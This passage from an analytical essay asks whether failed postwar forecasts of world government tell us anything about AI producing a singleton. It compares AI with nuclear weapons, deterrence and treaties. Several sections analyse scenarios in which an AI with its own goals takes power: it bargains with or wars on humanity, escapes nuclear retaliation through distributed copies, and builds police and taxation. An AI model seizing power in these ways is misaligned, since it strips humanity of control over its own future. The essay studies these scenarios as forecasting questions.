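It is also unclear which cases belong on the list. A wider reference class would include successes. Cannon helped kings subdue their nobles, and Wilkinson's 23 empires defeated every significant rival within their reach, though none governed the whole Earth. A narrower class, limited to technologies that can make plans and act on them, would have no past members.

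Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that so many people have predicted that technology will destroy civilisation that there may be a common pattern behind the predictions, but that we should still judge the reasoning for each one separately. The same applies to predictions of world government, so we should ask why the earlier forecasts failed and whether those reasons apply to AI.

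### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Many researchers have compared AI with nuclear weapons, mostly to find policies rather than to make forecasts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make this comparison. The researchers commonly point out that both technologies have civilian and military uses, came from scientific breakthroughs, and could cause global harm. They also list important differences: AI is mostly software, which is harder to inspect than uranium; private companies lead its development; it is changing very fast; and no event like Hiroshima has persuaded governments that the danger is real.

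Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite these differences because it supplies ideas such as deterrence, helps people avoid plans that have already failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She does not list estimating the chance of a singleton, which requires more similarity between AI and the bomb than these uses do. A policymaker can learn from the Baruch Plan that rivals reject schemes that preserve one side's lead. But to infer that AI will not unite the world because the bomb did not, we need to know that the same obstacles remain.

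Ord warns against using the history of the bomb as an exact guide, and compares it to the story of "another traveller’s journey in a nearby land". In 2022 he noted that the world was not on the brink of total war and that AI was not a weapon, so he hoped AI would not set off the same kind of arms race. That hope looks weaker now that governments and companies talk openly about winning a race to superintelligence.

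### Which obstacles remain

The table lists six reasons the earlier forecasts failed and whether each would also obstruct the three AI routes. "Yes" means it would. The ratings are inferences from the history and from the arguments discussed below. Nobody seems to have published a comparison in this form.

| Obstacle | One state or company pulls ahead | An AI takes power itself | States agree to joint control |
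|---|---|---|---|
| Need for consent | No | Only if several AIs have to agree with each other | Yes |
| Short monopoly | Yes, unless production speeds up along with research | Partly, if rival AIs are close behind | No, and rough equality may help |
| Unwillingness to strike first | Partly | Probably not | Does not apply |
| Nuclear retaliation | Yes, unless AI advances faster than rivals can respond | Partly | Yes, because it makes agreement less urgent |
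| Nationalism | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Partial regimes as substitutes | Partly, if they limit the leader | Partly, if they keep AI controllable | Yes |

Nationalism and the need for consent were already obstacles to the third route in 1946. The Soviet bomb and the Non-Proliferation Treaty later gave governments further reasons not to unite. The first two routes are harder to judge.

### Could a leading state escape retaliation?

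In the first column, nuclear retaliation matters most. A state with superintelligence could not safely give orders to Russia or China while they could still destroy its cities. To remove that threat, it would have to destroy all their weapons at once, cut the communications that let them order a launch, or shoot down whatever they fired.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that they doubt AI will soon make any of the three methods reliable. Radar hardly works in seawater, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could be disastrous. Lorries carrying missiles can hide under bridges or nets.

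Missile defence is no easier. According to Winter-Levy, the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over twenty years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly could not stop Russia's. Killing the enemy's leaders might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order retaliation if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

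Lalwani and Winter-Levy's best argument is that the attacker needs everything to work the first time, without a full rehearsal, while the defender only has to make the attacker doubt that it will. Many defences are cheap, such as decoy lorries or underwater loudspeakers that play recordings of a submarine. The defender therefore doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's. During parts of the Cold War the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines quite well, but never well enough to make a first strike safe.

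Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, takes the other side. He thinks retaliation has remained possible mainly because preventing it would cost too much. By the mid-2030s, he argues, AI could do most of the intellectual work in designing and making military hardware and cut the hardware's cost by a factor of ten. The leading state could then afford fleets of radar satellites to spot submarine wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

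In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender goes bankrupt first. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage. But that would take a hundredfold reduction, and he predicts a tenfold one. The two weapons would then cost the same, and the rival could still add cheap decoys.

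Pimpale's accounting evidence is also a little thin. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development took 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales took another 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% went to manufacturing and launches. Even if AI did all the research, administration and sales for free, total costs would fall only by a factor of about two or three. Pimpale expects AI to make components cheaper too, since much of their price also pays for engineering and testing. That may be right, but cutting costs by a factor of ten would also require large savings in manufacturing.

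Lalwani and Winter-Levy agree that a fast takeoff could change their conclusion. Winter-Levy says it depends on whether AI creates military advantages faster than other states can respond. Rivals would probably notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors, but they might not notice that an AI had become much better at finding submarines in data the United States already collected, which could leave them exposed without their knowing it. The fast-takeoff exception is therefore important, but it covers only some of the ways AI might improve.

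### How long a lead has to last

The American nuclear monopoly ended before the United States had enough bombs and aircraft to exploit it. Whether an AI lead would be decisive also depends on how long the leader would stay ahead and how long it would need to turn the lead into power. AI companies seem to be only months apart, while missile defences take years to build. At current speeds, an AI lead is less likely to be decisive than the American nuclear lead was.

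Much faster research alone would not reverse this, because factories, launch sites and shipyards would have to speed up too. AI and robots might speed them up, but that is a further assumption. Forecasters who go straight from a superintelligent researcher to a dominant state sometimes leave it out, much as Burnham moved too quickly from having the bomb to controlling the world.

The leader must also be willing to act. Lalwani asks us to imagine telling the president that an AI knows for certain where all of China's nuclear weapons are. He might not believe it, and even if he did, he might not risk the country on it. Truman was reluctant to use the bomb again partly because of how many people it would kill. Pimpale thinks this restraint could weaken, because very accurate missiles with small warheads might destroy an arsenal while killing tens of thousands of people rather than millions.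 A future president might find that easier to order but would still have to fear the weapons that survived, so unwillingness remains a partial obstacle.

### An AI with no cities to lose

Most of these obstacles depend on the leader being a human government. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein asks what would happen if AIs with their own goals were about as powerful as humanity. He starts from the standard theory that war destroys things both sides want, so they usually do better by bargaining. Bargaining fails when the two sides disagree about who would win, or when they can't trust each other to keep the terms.

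Goldstein thinks both problems would be worse with AIs. An AI's abilities are hard to measure, and an AI that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to respect today's bargain, because it will soon be able to demand a better one. Enemies often limit a war by sparing cities or stopping at a border, but AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory.

This last point also means that nuclear deterrence would work less well against an AI, although Goldstein's argument is about limiting wars. The Soviet Union could deter the United States by threatening the cities where Americans lived. An AI might have copies in many countries, in data centres that people also need. Retaliation could still hurt it, since it would depend on electricity and chips, and a large nuclear war would destroy a lot of both. But governments would have to destroy much of their own economies to carry out the threat.

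Goldstein does not predict a singleton, and the AIs he describes might not be united. He describes how separate AIs could begin with strikes and shared research, then set up a police force and later collect taxes. This resembles the gradual route from international offices to world government, and it could fail for the same reason if strong AIs preferred to stay independent. Copies of one system with the same goals might find it easier to unite than governments do, but nobody has shown that they would.

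His model also stops being useful if AI becomes far stronger than humanity. He compares that case to people stepping on anthills, where the weaker side can't resist enough to be worth bargaining with. Retaliation, nationalism and the need for consent are obstacles only if the weaker side can resist that much. If it can't, we can learn very little from their past effects.

### Agreement between rivals

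The nuclear record is most relevant to the third route, which depends on consent. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Pimpale likewise thinks a state with a large AI lead would have no incentive to sign a treaty that helped only its rivals.

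Today's short leads in AI are better for an agreement than the American atomic monopoly of 1946 was. Inspection is still a problem, because chips do not give off radiation and anybody can copy a finished model. Hatz notes that the researcher Mauricio Baker thinks inspectors could overcome these problems if they focused on the chips and governments prepared the methods in advance.

But a successful agreement might stop well short of a singleton. Emery-Xu and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, propose an "NPT+" that would limit the spread of advanced AI, set rules for its use and share the benefits. Governments could sign such a treaty and keep their armies and most of their independence, as the NPT's signatories did in 1968.

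Partial control may work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons. The non-proliferation treaty has been useful even though a few countries built bombs anyway, because the world can usually survive one more nuclear state. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could end the world, an AI treaty with a few exceptions might be nearly worthless. This is a reason to want stricter control than the 1968 treaty provides, but treating it as a reason to expect such control would repeat the mistake of 1945, when forecasters predicted world government because they thought it was needed.

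### Why AI might be an exception

People who think the old failures are weak evidence about AI can point out that past would-be rulers of the world ran short of people, as Burnham admitted the United States would. An AI that could do the work of inspectors, police and officials would remove that shortage. It could read every message in a conquered country and keep occupying it indefinitely.

It could also weaken nationalism. Strikes and boycotts helped end the European empires because rulers needed their subjects to work and buy things. A conqueror with robots might not need them to do either. None of the sources discussed here makes this argument about strikes, but it follows from what AI labour is supposed to do. If the conqueror is an AI, it may also not share the moral doubts and war-weariness that restrained the Americans after 1945.

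The argument that AI could succeed where earlier technologies failed is a good one because it addresses what they lacked. Atomic bombs could destroy a city but not govern it, and aircraft needed loyal pilots. AI could, at least in principle, supply the force and also do the work of the people needed to use it.

One reply is that forecasters also treated earlier technologies as exceptions. Wells thought fast transport had changed how large a state could be, and Burnham thought the bomb had made a balance of power impossible. Both had noticed something new, but they wrongly assumed that rivals would do too little in response or would be unable to use the technology themselves. Rivals can use AI too, including to run police forces, find spies and hide submarines.

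Economic strength has not made nuclear powers obedient either. Winter-Levy says the United States and South Korea have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output combined, yet have limited power to coerce it. He also mentions Vietnam and the Taliban, who defeated the United States without nuclear weapons or anything like its technology. These examples are strong evidence against assuming that the richest or cleverest state will rule. They are weaker evidence about a state with millions of artificial soldiers, because the Americans left both wars partly to stop losing people and money.

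The two arguments can both be right, because they apply to different sizes of lead. The history of the bomb is a reasonable guide if rivals' AI is a few months behind and they have time to respond, but a poor one if one system becomes far more capable than the rest before rivals can react. So the disagreement is mostly about how fast the takeoff would be and how quickly it would spread from software to factories, and we can't learn either from old forecasts of world government.

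### Which AI predictions lose most

The failed forecasts count most heavily against the prediction that governments will agree to joint control of AI because the danger requires it. Almost the same argument failed after 1945, and the same kind of governments and many of the same obstacles remain. However, few people now predict this. Miotti's ban and Plan A are proposals, and past failures show only that they will be hard to achieve.

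Of the AI predictions people have made, the failed forecasts cast the most doubt on those that give a near date for one state to turn an AI lead into control of the world. The probability of such a prediction depends heavily on the date and the number of steps. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of superintelligence by 2035. If it comes, she gives a 90% chance that one state has a large enough lead, then 90% that its leaders use it, and then 90% that rivals can't stop them. The chance of a singleton by this route is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 58%.

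The history of the bomb should make her less sure of the last three numbers, because the American nuclear monopoly failed at all three of those steps. That history has no bearing on the first number. If she lowers each of the last three to 60%, the result falls to about 17%. The 60% is arbitrary, but the example shows that a fairly modest change at each step removes most of the confidence in the forecast.

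The failed forecasts are only weak evidence against the claim that if an AI were far stronger than all of humanity, had its own goals and had no equal, it would form a singleton. No earlier case is similar enough. The claim could still be false, and anyone who uses it to predict a singleton must also argue that such an AI will exist, that it will want control, and that people will not stop it first. The failed forecasts are also weak evidence against Bostrom's view that a singleton will form eventually, since eighty years is a small part of the time he allows.

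A missed date is also weak evidence about whether the predicted event will happen later. In 1965 the American computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. He was clearly wrong about 1985, but his error was very weak evidence about what machines would do by 2026. In the same way, Szilard and Toynbee were wrong about 2000 and 2002, and *AI 2027* may prove wrong about 2030, but such errors don't show that a world government or a singleton will never come.
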